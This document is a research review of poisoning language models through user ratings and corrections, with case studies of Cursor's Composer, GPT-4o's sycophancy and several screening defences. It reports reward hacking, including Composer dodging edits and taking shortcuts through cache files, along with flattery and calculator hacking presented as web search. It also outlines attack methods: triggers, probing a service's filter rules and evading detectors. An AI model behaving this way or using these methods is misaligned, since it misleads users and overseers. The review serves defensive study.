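The insecure-code attack probably worked better in free text than the invented-animal attack because it required a smaller change. The model already knew how to write the program and only had to add one short setting, whereas the invented animal required it to replace its usual answer with an unfamiliar one. The poisoned code responses were also complete answers to a normal programming request, much like those another programmer would receive. On this evidence, teaching a model one small bad coding habit is a more realistic goal for an attacker than teaching it a new false belief.

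The damage would be easy to miss, because scores on TinyMMLU, a short test of general knowledge, stayed close to 60 percent in the forced-choice experiments whether or not the training data contained poison.

### A second training method and simulated users

Hilel and colleagues report little evidence for the claim, in the abstract of their current version, that the effects persist under Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), another common form of preference tuning. The two success rates they report with DPO are 11 and 5 percent, and the untrained model already preferred the false answer about invented animals 5 percent of the time in forced choice.

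DPO learns from pairs. For each prompt x it takes a preferred response w and a rejected response l, and minimizes

−log σ(β[r(x, w) − r(x, l)]),

where r, β and σ mean the same as in KTO. Only the gap between the two responses matters. Training can widen that gap by making the rejected response less likely, without making the preferred one much more likely, which might explain why the false sentence spread so little. Hilel and colleagues also kept the settings as close as they could to those for KTO, and other settings might suit DPO better. A service that collects single thumbs would have to combine them into pairs before using DPO at all.

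The experiments also had no real users. A program assembled the feedback logs and assigned every rating, so no attacker had to get the prompts past a provider's filters, and no honest user rated an answer about the same subject. Zephyr had already been trained on UltraFeedback, and Hilel and colleagues chose that data partly because it should barely change the model. Real feedback would push the model in many directions, and on popular subjects some of it would directly oppose the attacker's ratings. The tests covered two invented animals, four headlines and one security flaw. Hilel and colleagues told major model providers about the attack and acknowledge that those companies may already filter out such ratings.

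### Attackers who control more than the rating

An ordinary user's attack is weaker because the user cannot write the response. In another test, the attacker could put false statements about the animals directly into the data with a thumbs up attached. The model then preferred the false answer 97 percent of the time, compared with 65 percent when the attacker could only prompt and rate. The TinyMMLU score barely changed, from 63.2 to 62.9 percent.

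Earlier studies of preference poisoning typically assumed this kind of access. One is *PoisonBench* (2024), a benchmark of attacks meant either to insert particular content or to make the model behave worse in general.

A hired annotator falls somewhere between that attacker and a chat user. *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback* (Rando and Tramèr, 2023) considers an annotator who writes harmful requests ending in a secret word and marks the more harmful of the model's two responses as better. The annotator wants the model to obey any harmful request containing the word. The developer uses the annotators' choices to train a reward model, which predicts what people will prefer, and then trains the chat model to give responses that the reward model scores highly.

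Mislabeling 0.5 percent of the data, or 212 conversations, reduced the reward model's accuracy at picking the safer response from 75 to 44 percent when the trigger word was present. The chat model picked up the behavior only when about 5 percent of the data were mislabeled. KTO and DPO train the chat model directly on the ratings, so a provider that uses a separate reward model might be better protected than the results from Hilel and colleagues suggest. Neither group tested thumbs ratings from ordinary users in a system with a reward model.

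DPO can be much more vulnerable when the attacker knows more. In *Is Poisoning a Real Threat to LLM Alignment?*, Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) trained a model on clean comparisons and used it to find the examples where swapping the preferred and rejected responses would matter most. They then swapped those labels and added a trigger to the prompts. Changing 0.5 percent of the data this way did about as much harm as changing 4 percent at random. Without a trigger, the attacker had to change 25 percent, even when choosing the examples carefully.

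DPO is therefore not resistant to poisoning in general, and the weak result for ordinary users may be due to the attack method. But a chat user could not easily carry out the stronger attack, which requires access to the comparisons and a model trained on them. The most influential examples for Llama 2 also had almost no overlap with those for the other two models tested.

### An earlier attack on code generators

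Users of coding assistants can sometimes write the training response themselves. When a programmer corrects a suggestion, the service may save the corrected code as an example of what the model should have written. *FDI* (Sun, Du and colleagues, 2024) described how to exploit this a year before the attack on ratings. The attacker opens accounts that share their data, submits unfinished code from public projects and edits the suggestions to include something harmful. A script can repeat this as often as the service allows, and the attacker doesn't have to get the model to produce the harmful text.

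Some services accept only certain edits. Sun and colleagues mention two systems that discard code with syntax errors and one, Jigsaw, that ignores suggestions the user has changed heavily. An attacker can discover such rules by submitting groups of test examples, each designed to satisfy a different set of possible rules, and seeing which groups affect the next version. Once the service has updated, the attacker can send a few ordinary queries to check whether the real attack worked.

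Sun and colleagues tried two attacks on systems they had built from published designs.

- A copy of Jigsaw, running on GPT-3.5, looked up earlier user corrections and added them to new prompts as examples. Malicious instructions hidden in those corrections made it suggest code that ran remote commands or opened harmful web addresses.
- A code-completion system based on the open-source program Fauxpilot kept training on users' corrections. A small number of crafted examples made it suggest vulnerable code, advertisements and malicious software libraries when a trigger appeared.

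Only the second attack changed the model's weights. The first poisoned a store of examples, much like the attacks on agents' saved notes, and the operator could undo it by deleting the poisoned entries. Sun and colleagues tested existing defenses and found them ineffective.

Neither demonstration involved a commercial service, though GitHub's terms allow training on suggestions that individual Copilot customers have modified. Sun and colleagues list seven parts of a code generator that developers have improved with user feedback, including the filter that blocks insecure suggestions. An attacker could train that filter to allow code with a particular flaw without altering the main model.

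### Does the number of poisoned examples matter more than their share?

A large service's size protects it well if an attack's success depends mostly on the share of ratings that are poisoned. But if success depends mostly on the number of poisoned ratings, a few hundred could be enough, however many honest users there are.

Hilel and colleagues argue that the number of poisoned examples matters more than their proportion. They combined up to 1,000 poisoned examples about the false headlines with up to 10,000 ordinary ones and trained 240 models for each combination. They report a forced-choice success rate of 73 percent with 100 poisoned examples among 10,000 ordinary ones, or about 1 percent of the data. However, an earlier version of their paper gives 73 percent as the result for 1,000 poisoned examples among 10,000 ordinary ones, or about 9 percent. It gives 85 percent for the same number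 among 2,000, which would mean that the extra ordinary data weakened the attack somewhat.

Stronger evidence comes from Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion weights, and gave the larger models proportionally more text. At every model size, 250 poisoned documents were enough to teach a model to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase, but 100 were not. For the largest model, 250 documents made up only 0.00016 percent of the training text.

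Souly and colleagues also found this pattern in fine-tuning, the later stage of training that uses ratings. They trained Llama-3.1-8B to comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger. The attack's success rate depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, even when they increased the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples.

When Souly and colleagues packed many poisoned examples into the same training batch, it took more of them for the attack to work, perhaps because the model has to be trained on poisoned data in a certain number of separate steps. Further training on clean text gradually weakened the attack.

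Other studies support the opposite view, that the poisoning rate matters more than the number of poisoned prompts. Rando and Tramèr suggest this because their backdoor was weaker after two passes with 3 percent of the data poisoned than after one pass at 5 percent, even though the two passes included more poisoned prompts. This is weak evidence, because the second pass repeated the same prompts and also doubled the model's exposure to clean data.

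*Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences* (Nika, Nöther and colleagues, 2025) derives mathematical limits on how many comparisons an attacker must add to force a model into a chosen behavior. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) takes these limits to mean that the required number of comparisons grows in proportion to the size of the original dataset.

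Yang and colleagues' own result, for an attacker who reverses existing labels, shows why this can happen. They study DPO with a simplified model whose preferences depend on a weighted sum of features. To hold the model exactly at the target behavior, the attacker has to reverse at least

‖g‖ / (2β)

labels, where ‖g‖ is the strength with which the clean data would pull the model away from that behavior. If ‖g‖ is 40 and β is 0.1, the minimum is 200. Doubling the dataset with more comparisons of the same kind roughly doubles the pull, and so raises the minimum to about 400.

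These findings are easier to reconcile if we consider the subject of the clean data. In the mathematical model, more clean data of the same kind counteract the attack more strongly. In the experiments, Hilel and colleagues added clean data unrelated to the false headlines. Souly and colleagues, in their fine-tuning tests, varied only the number of harmless examples. For every poisoned example, they included one harmful request without the trigger, which the model learned to refuse, so poison always made up half of the examples about harmful requests. Both experiments show that unrelated data dilute an attack very little. They don't show what happens when honest users give a lot of feedback on the attacker's subject.

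Honest users' votes do little to counteract a secret trigger, because honest users never type it. They can counteract a false claim about the S&P 500, because many people ask about the stock market and would presumably rate the correct answer highly. The near-constant number of poisoned samples that Souly and colleagues found is therefore a better guide to hidden triggers, or to obscure subjects like the wag, than to false claims about popular subjects.

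Clean data can even help the attacker. In *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026), a model wrote 5,000 lists of numbers for a user named Michael while instructed to answer only in German. The lists contained no German words. A second copy of the model, trained on these lists alone, never answered in German. When the training data also included 100,000 lists written for other users without the German instruction, the trained model answered 72 percent of Michael's questions in German and everyone else's in English.

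Clarke and colleagues suggest that the clean lists help the model link German to the trigger name. In poisoned data alone, German could go with either the name or the task of listing numbers, and the model tends to associate it with the task. The clean lists rule out that association, so the name becomes the better explanation. With the total fixed at 30,000 examples, the effect was strongest when 30 percent were poisoned and vanished when all were.

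Neither the number of poisoned examples nor their share of the data predicts these results on its own. The attack still needed a minimum number of poisoned examples. In a similar experiment with old-fashioned bird names, 600 poisoned examples changed 77 percent of one model's answers, but 100 changed only 8 percent. The clean data also had to resemble the poisoned data. General instructions on unrelated subjects weakened the effect instead of strengthening it. Clarke and colleagues fine-tuned models on complete responses, so we don't yet know whether poisoning through ratings works the same way.

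These studies don't show how many upvotes or downvotes it would take to change a large commercial assistant. Hilel and colleagues compared the effects of the number and share of poisoned examples using training sets of at most 11,000 examples, and the largest model that Souly and colleagues trained from scratch had 13 billion weights. Souly and colleagues found the same pattern when they fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's service, but customers of that service upload complete examples rather than rating responses. They also did not test whether a backdoor planted in the first stage of training survives the later stages that turn a model into a safe assistant, or whether more complicated behavior takes more poisoned examples. A more informative experiment would keep the number of poisoned ratings fixed and gradually add honest ratings on the same subject.

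## Cursor's Composer and GPT-4o: release checks on models trained from live feedback

Cursor and OpenAI have each described a commercial model that learned unwanted behavior from training on live feedback. Neither company reported an attacker, but a poisoned update would have to pass the same kinds of tests before reaching users.

### From autocomplete to Composer

Cursor took the name Grok Build at the end of November 2026, as Bonifacic reported in *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (2026). Cursor published its accounts of training on live feedback before the name change. It first used the method on Tab, the autocomplete model that suggests a programmer's next edit. Releasing a new Tab checkpoint and collecting the data for the next one took 1.5 to 2 hours.

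Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, give a simplified version of the reward. A suggestion earns 0.75 if the programmer accepts it and −0.25 if the programmer rejects it, and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is p, the average reward for showing a suggestion is

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25,

so training favors suggestions with more than a 25 percent chance of acceptance. The resulting model made 21 percent fewer suggestions than the previous one, and programmers accepted them at a 28 percent higher rate.

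Under this reward, one false acceptance cancels out three honest rejections. Suppose honest programmers accept a certain suggestion 20 percent of the time, so training teaches the model to withhold it. If an attacker saw slightly more than 6 percent of the suggestion's appearances and accepted it every time, the overall acceptance rate would rise above 25 percent, and training would teach the model to show it instead. Cursor's actual reward also depends on the suggestion's size and on what the model might suggest next, so the real threshold could be quite different.

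In March 2026, Cursor described a similar process for Composer, which writes and edits code on request. Each cycle has four stages.

1. Collect billions of tokens from users' interactions with the current checkpoint and convert their reactions into rewards.
2. Calculate how to adjust all the model's weights.
3. Run the new version through test suites to look for significant regressions.
4. Release it if the results are good.

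The cycle takes about five hours. Cursor compared versions of Composer 1.5 in an A/B test, giving some users the new version and others the old one. The share of edits that stayed in the codebase rose by 2.28 percent, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13 percent, and response time fell by 10.3 percent. Jackson and colleagues do not give the number of users or checkpoints behind these figures. They report that the rewards are noisy and that progress requires large batches, which suggests that a few ordinary ratings would have little effect on the model's general behavior.

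The main test before release is CursorBench. According to the Cursor Research Team's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), its tasks come from the work of Cursor's engineers, and the median task requires changing 181 lines of code. Cursor also has smaller tests of how the model handles ambiguous requests, follows instructions, responds to interruptions and refrains from editing when a user only asks a question. Another test grades code quality and might catch a crude security flaw. None of these tests checks specifically for planted behavior.

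### Broken tool calls and too many questions

Composer reads files and runs programs by issuing commands called tool calls. Cursor originally discarded training examples that contained an invalid call, so these calls went unpenalized, while a valid attempt that failed could receive a negative reward. Training therefore made valid attempts less likely on tasks where Composer usually failed. This left more probability for invalid calls, and Composer began to produce them on those tasks. Cursor fixed the problem by counting invalid calls as negative examples. Jackson and colleagues do not explain how the company found the problem.

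A data filter caused the problem, and any rule for discarding examples can have this side effect. A provider that drops suspicious conversations from training also removes any penalty the model would have received in them.

In the other failure, part of the reward depended on the edits Composer made. The model could avoid losing reward for bad code by asking a clarifying question instead of attempting a risky edit. Some questions are useful, but nothing in the reward limited them, and the rate of editing began to fall steeply. Cursor noticed this through monitoring and changed the reward function.

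Each cycle trains on traffic from the deployed checkpoint, so both habits presumably grew in versions that had already passed the release tests. A test for unnecessary editing would not have caught the second habit, because a model that rarely edits does well on it.

Jackson and colleagues argue that live training makes such failures easier to catch than simulated training does, because real users object when the model stops doing its job. This is true of habits that annoy people, but a programmer who receives working code with a security check turned off has no reason to complain. The edit stays in the codebase and the programmer sends no dissatisfied message, so the insecure code would count as a success on both of Cursor's measures of quality.

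Scores also failed to reveal some faults in later training on artificial tasks. In one task, the model had to rebuild a deleted feature, and it recovered part of the missing code from a leftover cache file. In another, it decompiled a Java program to reconstruct the code it needed. Monitoring agents found these shortcuts, according to Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5*. A monitor that reads the model's actions can notice a suspicious route to a correct result, which a test of the result alone cannot.

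### How ratings helped make GPT-4o flattering

OpenAI combines several reward signals when it trains ChatGPT's models, such as correctness, safety and whether users like the response. In April 2025, an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The new version flattered people and encouraged their anger, doubts and impulsive plans. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) reports that when one user jokingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe," ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential.

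In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, released on April 29, OpenAI wrote that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. Three days later, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gave a fuller account. The update had also changed how the model used memory and more recent data, and each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI's early assessment was that together the changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

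A small numerical example shows how adding a signal can reverse what training teaches. Suppose a user shares a weak business plan. The main signal gives an honest critique 0.8 and a flattering reply 0.6, while the signal from ratings gives them 0.5 and 0.9. If the ratings have weight w and the main signal has weight 1 − w, the critique's advantage is

0.2(1 − w) − 0.4w = 0.2 − 0.6w.

Training favors the critique when the ratings have 30 percent of the weight and flattery when they have 35 percent, though most of the reward comes from the main signal in both cases. OpenAI has not published the reward weights it used.

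The GPT-4o episode is good evidence that ratings can change how a large commercial assistant writes, which the experiments on Zephyr-7B could not establish. It is weaker evidence of how many malicious accounts an attacker would need. Flattery was rewarded by ordinary users with similar tastes, and there may have been a great many of them. Someone trying to plant an unpopular claim could not count on ordinary users to reward it.

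### The tests that GPT-4o passed

OpenAI had several opportunities to stop the update.

| Check | Result before release |
|---|---|
| Fixed tests of ability and behavior | Generally good |
| A/B test with a small number of users | Users seemed to like the new version |
| Hands-on testing by experts | Some testers felt that the model's behavior was slightly off |
| Test for sycophancy | None in the release process |

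The safety tests that could block a release mostly covered malicious users seeking dangerous help, and did not check for excessive praise of an ordinary user's plan.

Accounts of the experts' warning differ. OpenAI wrote that hands-on testing had not explicitly flagged sycophancy and that some testers were more concerned about tone and style. But three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had opened a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. OpenAI released the model because it did well in A/B tests, where people who tried it preferred its responses and were more likely to return each day.

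The A/B test was a poor check because it relied on the kind of feedback that had helped cause the problem. OpenAI looked at thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use, and a model that has learned to win approval by flattering users will probably do well on all three. Poisoning through ratings could be even harder to detect with an A/B test, because an attacker whose accounts are in the test group can also upvote the poisoned version.

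### The rollback and what changed afterward

The release began on Thursday, April 24, and reached all users the next day. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users at the time. Complaints followed quickly, and by Sunday OpenAI had decided the model was not behaving acceptably. Late that night, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours because the company wanted to avoid causing new faults.

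Restoring an earlier checkpoint did not fully remove the problem. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the restored version, from late March, was also too flattering. OpenAI kept it because going back further would have lost gains in mathematics, science and coding. A provider that discovered poisoning late, after months of useful training on top of a damaged version, would face the same choice.

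OpenAI promised to treat behavior problems as grounds for blocking a release, even when numerical results looked good. It added tests for sycophancy, gave more weight to hands-on testing and planned an optional early-access stage for some updates. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (August 2025) also describes training against sycophancy directly, using a sycophancy score as a reward signal.

Once OpenAI knew to look for sycophancy, it could measure and reduce it. On a fixed test, the average sycophancy score fell from 0.145 for GPT-4o to 0.052 for the main GPT-5 model. Some improvement was likely, since OpenAI had trained the model on a sycophancy score. Early measurements on real traffic, which are more convincing, showed that sycophantic responses were 69 percent less common among free users and 75 percent among paying users.

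OpenAI continued to use live feedback with GPT-5, which launched with a router, a program that chooses which model answers each message. OpenAI trained the router continuously on signals that included users' preferences and their decisions to switch models. Poisoning a router would change which model answers a message, but not the weights of the models it chooses from.

### Looking for a change nobody has reported

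General benchmarks can show that a model has become worse at mathematics or coding, but they rarely include questions about the subject an attacker has chosen. In the *LLM Hypnosis* experiments, general-knowledge scores barely changed. To find a planted change, a provider needs to test the model on specific subjects.

Testers can ask the old and new checkpoints the same questions, a comparison similar to the one Bursztein recommends for spam filters. The questions might cover elections, medicines, large companies and common security mistakes in code. Each question needs to be asked many times, because a poisoned model may give the false answer only occasionally. If it does so 11 percent of the time, the free-text rate for the invented animals in *LLM Hypnosis*, a tester needs 26 responses for a 95 percent chance of seeing the false answer at least once. If the rate is 1 percent, the tester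 needs 299.

Reviewing the differences in answers would be a bigger obstacle than computing power. Asking 10,000 questions 26 times each, with 500 tokens per response, would produce 130 million tokens, compared with the billions that Cursor collects per cycle. But if random variation set off an alarm on 1 percent of the questions, staff would have to check 100 false alarms per checkpoint, or nearly 500 a day at Cursor's fastest pace. Answers also change for good reasons, such as a new drug warning.

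The provider can learn more from each test question by checking the probabilities the model assigns to possible answers as well as the answer it writes. In *LLM Hypnosis*, forced-choice questions, which make the model pick from given answers, revealed false claims that it seldom wrote unprompted. But the tester has to know or guess the false claim to write such a question. No published study measures how often test questions written without knowledge of an attack would catch a poisoned update.

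OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes a broader method that does not require anyone to write questions. The company takes recent conversations, removes the old model's last response and has the new model write a replacement. Another model then grades the replacements for misbehavior. OpenAI tested the method on about 1.3 million conversations from users who allowed it to use their data, with account details removed.

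Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, checked the forecasts against what happened after release. In 13 cases, the frequency of a behavior changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The replay correctly predicted the direction of the change in 12 of them, while predictions based on OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts were right in 7. The median forecast was off by a factor of 1.5.

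Results were weaker for GPT-5.4, where the forecasts were no more accurate overall than assuming that the new model would misbehave as often as the old one. The largest error concerned what OpenAI calls calculator hacking, in which the model does arithmetic with a browser tool but presents the action as a web search. The replay predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses, and the actual rate was 35.2. Williams and colleagues attribute most of the large errors to differences between the simulation and the live service, which engineers may be able to fix.

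The replay can find a fault that nobody has anticipated. Williams and colleagues found in retrospect that it would have revealed calculator hacking before GPT-5.1 was released. But calculator hacking was fairly common, and OpenAI does not expect the replay to measure behavior that occurs in fewer than 1 in 200,000 messages. If a poisoned subject comes up once in 500,000 conversations and the model gives the false answer 11 percent of the time, a replay of a million conversations would have only about a 20 percent chance of producing that answer even once, and the grader would still have to recognize it as false. A secret trigger would not appear in honest users' conversations.

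Williams and colleagues did not test the method on poisoned models. A provider could try replaying the conversations that went into the update, since these would include the attacker's prompts. The wag prompt, for example, should make the new version choose the false sentence much more often than the old version does. Successful legitimate training would also produce large changes, so someone would still have to separate those from the changes caused by an attack.

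Outsiders can run a rougher version of the replay on public conversations. Forecasts from 100,000 conversations in the WildChat dataset were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from OpenAI's recent private data. Researchers could therefore examine a new model to some extent without the provider's help, though they would be even less likely than the provider to find a rare planted behavior.

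### Slower releases and restored checkpoints

A provider can limit the damage from a change it has missed by first giving the new version to a small group, such as 1 percent of users, and watching for problems. However, a small group produces little evidence about a narrow subject. If people ask about a poisoned topic 1,000 times a day, a 1 percent trial would include ten of those questions. At a false-answer rate of 11 percent, about one person a day would see the false claim, and that person might well believe it.

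Monitoring after release has a similar weakness when it depends on users' reactions. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes using reasoning models to find failures from the way people respond to them. Such a system can use a person's anger at a broken program as evidence of a failure, but it has no such evidence when someone quietly accepts a false claim.

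Staged release is particularly awkward for a service like Cursor. Its training method works best on responses from the newest checkpoint, but a checkpoint released to 1 percent of users takes about a hundred times as long to collect the same amount of traffic. A larger trial group shortens the wait but exposes more people to the new checkpoint.

Holding every checkpoint for inspection has a similar drawback. Adding a 24-hour wait to Composer's five-hour cycle would cut the maximum from four or five releases a day to fewer than one. Cursor could keep training on responses from the older version in the meantime, but Jackson and colleagues warn that this makes training harder and raises the risk of pushing a behavior too far. An extra day would matter little to a provider that releases a model every few months. Neither company has published a test of how much poisoning a delay would prevent.

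Restoring a clean model depends on how quickly someone notices the damage. OpenAI needed about two days to notice a fault in everyday conversations. In that time, Cursor could release nine more checkpoints, each trained partly on responses from the faulty ones before it. If the poison had entered before the complaints began, the provider would need a record of which data went into each checkpoint, and would have to test older versions until it found one without the specific behavior. Jackson and colleagues do not describe how Cursor would do this, and OpenAI's 24 hours covered only the return to a version it had already chosen.

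## Screening queries and accounts before training

If a provider keeps poisoned records out of the training data, it doesn't have to search for a clean checkpoint. To find these records, it can inspect the text of each query, how training on the query changes the model, or the history of the account that sent it. Researchers have tested all three methods, but only some of the tests include an attacker trying to evade the screen.

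### Reading the text

One of the simplest screens checks only the answer that wins the vote in test-time reinforcement learning (TTRL). If that answer isn't a number, Khattar and colleagues give every rollout a reward of zero. Because all the rewards are equal, the prompt doesn't change the weights. The rule suits a service that trains on mathematics, because the winning answer to a plain jailbreak prompt is usually a word.

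The filter worked in one of three runs. In that run, plain jailbreak prompts were mixed into the problems for Qwen-0.5B. Refusals did not increase, and the model kept its gains in mathematics. The filter failed in the other two runs, on Qwen-0.5B and Qwen-1.5B, where each prompt combined a harmful request with a mathematics problem. The winning answer to these prompts was a number, so the filter left the rewards in place. The filter also prevents the model from learning from honest multiple-choice questions that it answers with a letter.

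A screen that checks the query itself should do better against combined prompts, because the harmful request is visible in the query. Feng and colleagues tested this on their chat service. Qwen3Guard, a language model that labels text as safe or unsafe, checked each of the first 11 queries separately, and the service ended the session at the first one labeled unsafe. The service ended all 100 attack sessions before the final request, on average at turn 6.56.

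By then, the service had usually trained on five or six of the attacker's queries. These were the mildest in the sequence and, judging by the control with harmless text, probably did little damage. Ending the session still matters, because a service that left the flagged queries out of training but answered them would remain open to the ordinary jailbreak, which often succeeds without any updates to the model.

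Feng and colleagues do not report how often Qwen3Guard would have ended an ordinary session. They ran a different detector, but not Qwen3Guard, on 400 ordinary sessions built from real users' conversations. The missing rate matters because the classifier has 11 chances per session to make a mistake. If it wrongly flags 1 percent of ordinary queries, and its mistakes are independent, it will end about one ordinary session in ten.

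The same paper has some evidence on how often other safety classifiers raise false alarms. People labeled 200 model responses from attack sessions as harmful or benign, and three classifiers judged the same responses. Each classifier wrongly marked between 20 and 26 responses as harmful, and one also missed 46 harmful responses. Everyday conversations would probably contain fewer borderline cases than attack sessions.

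The attack was undisguised, and the updates had not consistently helped the two stealthier series of queries. Text that is mild enough to pass the screen may therefore be too mild to weaken the model's refusals. But neither series was designed to poison the adapter, and Feng and colleagues did not try to write queries that would pass the screen and still have the desired effect on the weights.

An attacker who wants to plant a false statement does not face this dilemma. The wag prompt, for example, contains nothing harmful for a safety classifier to detect. The provider could search for prompts with that unusual form, but the attacker could reword them. To recognize such statements as false, the screen would need reliable knowledge of every subject on which people rate answers.

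### Measuring the change in the model

Another option is to ignore the wording and measure what an update does. Feng and colleagues tested a detector that Antonelli and colleagues had designed for this purpose. It uses 100 harmful requests, each paired with the beginning of a compliant answer or a similar reference text, and measures the model's perplexity on that text before and after the update. A fall means that the model has become more likely to write the text. If D is the fall in perplexity for each pair, the detector's score is

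d = (mean of D) / (standard deviation of D).

The detector raises an alarm when d exceeds a threshold, which Antonelli and colleagues had set at 0.770 for Qwen3-8B.

The detector flagged none of the 100 attack sessions, 73 of which had succeeded. Each attack had mainly taught the adapter to comply with one request, but the detector looks for a consistent change across all 100 reference texts. Suppose an attack lowers the perplexity of one reference text and leaves the other 99 unchanged. The mean fall across the texts is then a hundredth of that one text's fall, and the standard deviation is a tenth of it, so their ratio, d, is 0.1 however large the fall is.

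Feng and colleagues recalibrated the detector's threshold on half the sessions, allowing at most 2 percent false alarms, but it still missed all 50 attacks in the other half. They also scored each of the 11 updates separately and used the highest score. At the original threshold, this version flagged 80 percent of the attack sessions and 81 percent of the ordinary ones. When they recalibrated it to allow up to 10 percent false alarms, it flagged 6 of the 50 remaining attack sessions and 6 of the 200 remaining ordinary ones.

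The test that protected SpamBayes from dictionary attacks had the same weakness, since it missed most attack emails aimed at a single future message. A provider could choose reference texts on the subject of each session instead of a fixed set, but would then have to distinguish poisoning from legitimate learning, because the update is supposed to make text on that subject more predictable.

### Judging users by their other contributions

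One wrong rating may be a slip, but someone who gives eight wrong ratings out of ten is probably careless or malicious. Researchers at Meta tried to use such patterns after the company opened its chatbot BlenderBot 3 to adults in the United States in August 2022. *BlenderBot 3* (Shuster, Xu and colleagues, 2022) explains that the company planned to train on the conversations in large batches, not continuously. Training in batches gives a provider time to consider all of a user's contributions together.

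*Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case* (Ju, Xu and colleagues, 2022) describes a test in which a model learns from users' labels to tell safe messages from unsafe ones. Each training set has 200 messages from about 20 simulated users, half of them honest and half trolls. A standard troll gives the wrong label 80 percent of the time.

To find suspicious labels, they divide the data into parts, train a model on all but one part and have it predict the labels in the part it has not seen. The simplest method removes each label that disagrees with the prediction. Another removes everything from users whose labels disagree too often. A combined method removes the worst users entirely, along with the disputed labels of everyone else. The last method gives each label a trust score,

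s = αf + (1 − α)g,

where f is the probability that the model assigns to the user's label, g is the average of f over the same user's other labels, and α sets the balance between them. Suppose α is 0.5 and the model is undecided about a label, so f is 0.5. The score is 0.7 if the user's other labels average 0.9, but 0.35 if they average 0.2. With a cutoff of 0.5, the provider keeps the first user's label and discards the second's.

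The table gives the error rates of models trained on the remaining data.

| Method | No trolls | Standard trolls | "Gaslight" trolls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep everything | 4% | 31% | 21% |
| Remove disputed labels | 5% | 19% | 31% |
| Remove suspicious users | 6% | 23% | 38% |
| Remove both | 5% | 12% | 28% |
| Use the trust score | 4% | 15% | 30% |
| Perfect knowledge of the trolls | 4% | 8% | 5% |

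Against standard trolls, the combined method performed closest to a method with perfect knowledge. It caught 83 percent of the bad examples, but only 54 percent of what it removed was bad. When there were no trolls, it did slight harm by removing some honest labels.

Gaslight trolls submit only cleverly disguised abuse and always label it safe. Every screening method in the table produced a worse model against them than no screening did. Ju and colleagues suggest this is partly because the training data contain no correctly labeled examples of such messages. Removing suspicious users eliminated 63 percent of the trolls' bad examples and no good ones, yet the error rate rose from 21 to 38 percent.

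An attack on an obscure subject resembles the gaslight case. If only the attacker has rated statements about an imaginary animal, the provider has no honest ratings to compare them with. An attacker with several accounts can also make the comparison misleading, because the false ratings from one account will seem to confirm those from another.

On real messages to BlenderBot 3, judging each message alongside the user's other messages also worked better than judging it alone. *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions* (Xu, Ju and colleagues, 2023) applied user removal to 94,428 real thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which raised the accuracy of a reward model trained on them only slightly, from 80.7 to 82.0 percent. Training on 22,928 labels from paid annotators gave 88.8 percent, so collecting careful labels helped much more than cleaning up the public's ratings.

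One reason may be that real users leave little history to judge them by. The simulated users supplied about ten labels each, but on the real site only 19 percent of conversations contained a rating, and those that did averaged two or three ratings.

A user's behavior in conversation was also a poor guide to the quality of their ratings. About 30 percent of BlenderBot 3's users sent toxic messages or tried to provoke the bot, but they were usually right when they marked a response as off topic. Annotators judged 36 percent of those responses to be good, compared with 77 percent of the responses that the same group left unrated. Ordinary users often disagreed with the annotators, who approved of 54 percent of the responses those users had marked as nonsensical. A screen that treats disagreement as a sign of malice would remove many honest users.

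### Fake voters on model rankings

Public rankings of AI models provide more evidence about attackers who adapt to screening. On Chatbot Arena, now called LMArena, a visitor enters a prompt and votes for the better of two unnamed models' answers. The site uses the votes to rank models, not to train them, but like a developer who trains on user feedback, it has to decide which strangers' preferences to trust.

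Huang, Nasr and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards*, estimated the effort needed to manipulate a leaderboard. An attacker has to recognize the target model from its answers, and a simple classifier based on word counts could do this with more than 95 percent accuracy for most models. In a simulation using past votes, moving the fifth-ranked model to first place took 3,127 votes. The attacker had to submit about 206,000 prompts to cast that many votes, because the target appeared in few of the random pairs.

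If N is the number of prompts and m is the number each account may send, the total cost is

⌈N/m⌉ × cost per account + N × cost per prompt + cost of the classifier,

where ⌈N/m⌉ is N/m rounded up. Without limits, one account is enough, and the attack costs little more than the $440 needed to build the classifier. If the site rejects repeated prompts, the attacker needs a new prompt and classifier each time, at about $2.20. For 206,000 prompts, that comes to about $450,000.

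These measures would do much less to stop someone from poisoning a model through ratings, because that attacker does not have to wait for a particular model to appear and may need only a few hundred ratings. At ten ratings per account, 500 ratings require 50 accounts.

Huang and colleagues also tested a way to detect dishonest voters. It calculates how likely a user's votes would be if the user shared the public's preferences, and flags the user if fewer than 1 percent of simulated honest voters have a record at least as unlikely. This catches an attacker who votes for the target whenever it appears and votes at random otherwise. But an attacker who follows the public ranking when the target is absent can easily avoid detection.

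The site could respond by publishing a slightly inaccurate ranking, so that anyone who copies the errors stands out. In the simulations, larger errors made attackers easier to detect but made the ranking less useful to everyone else.

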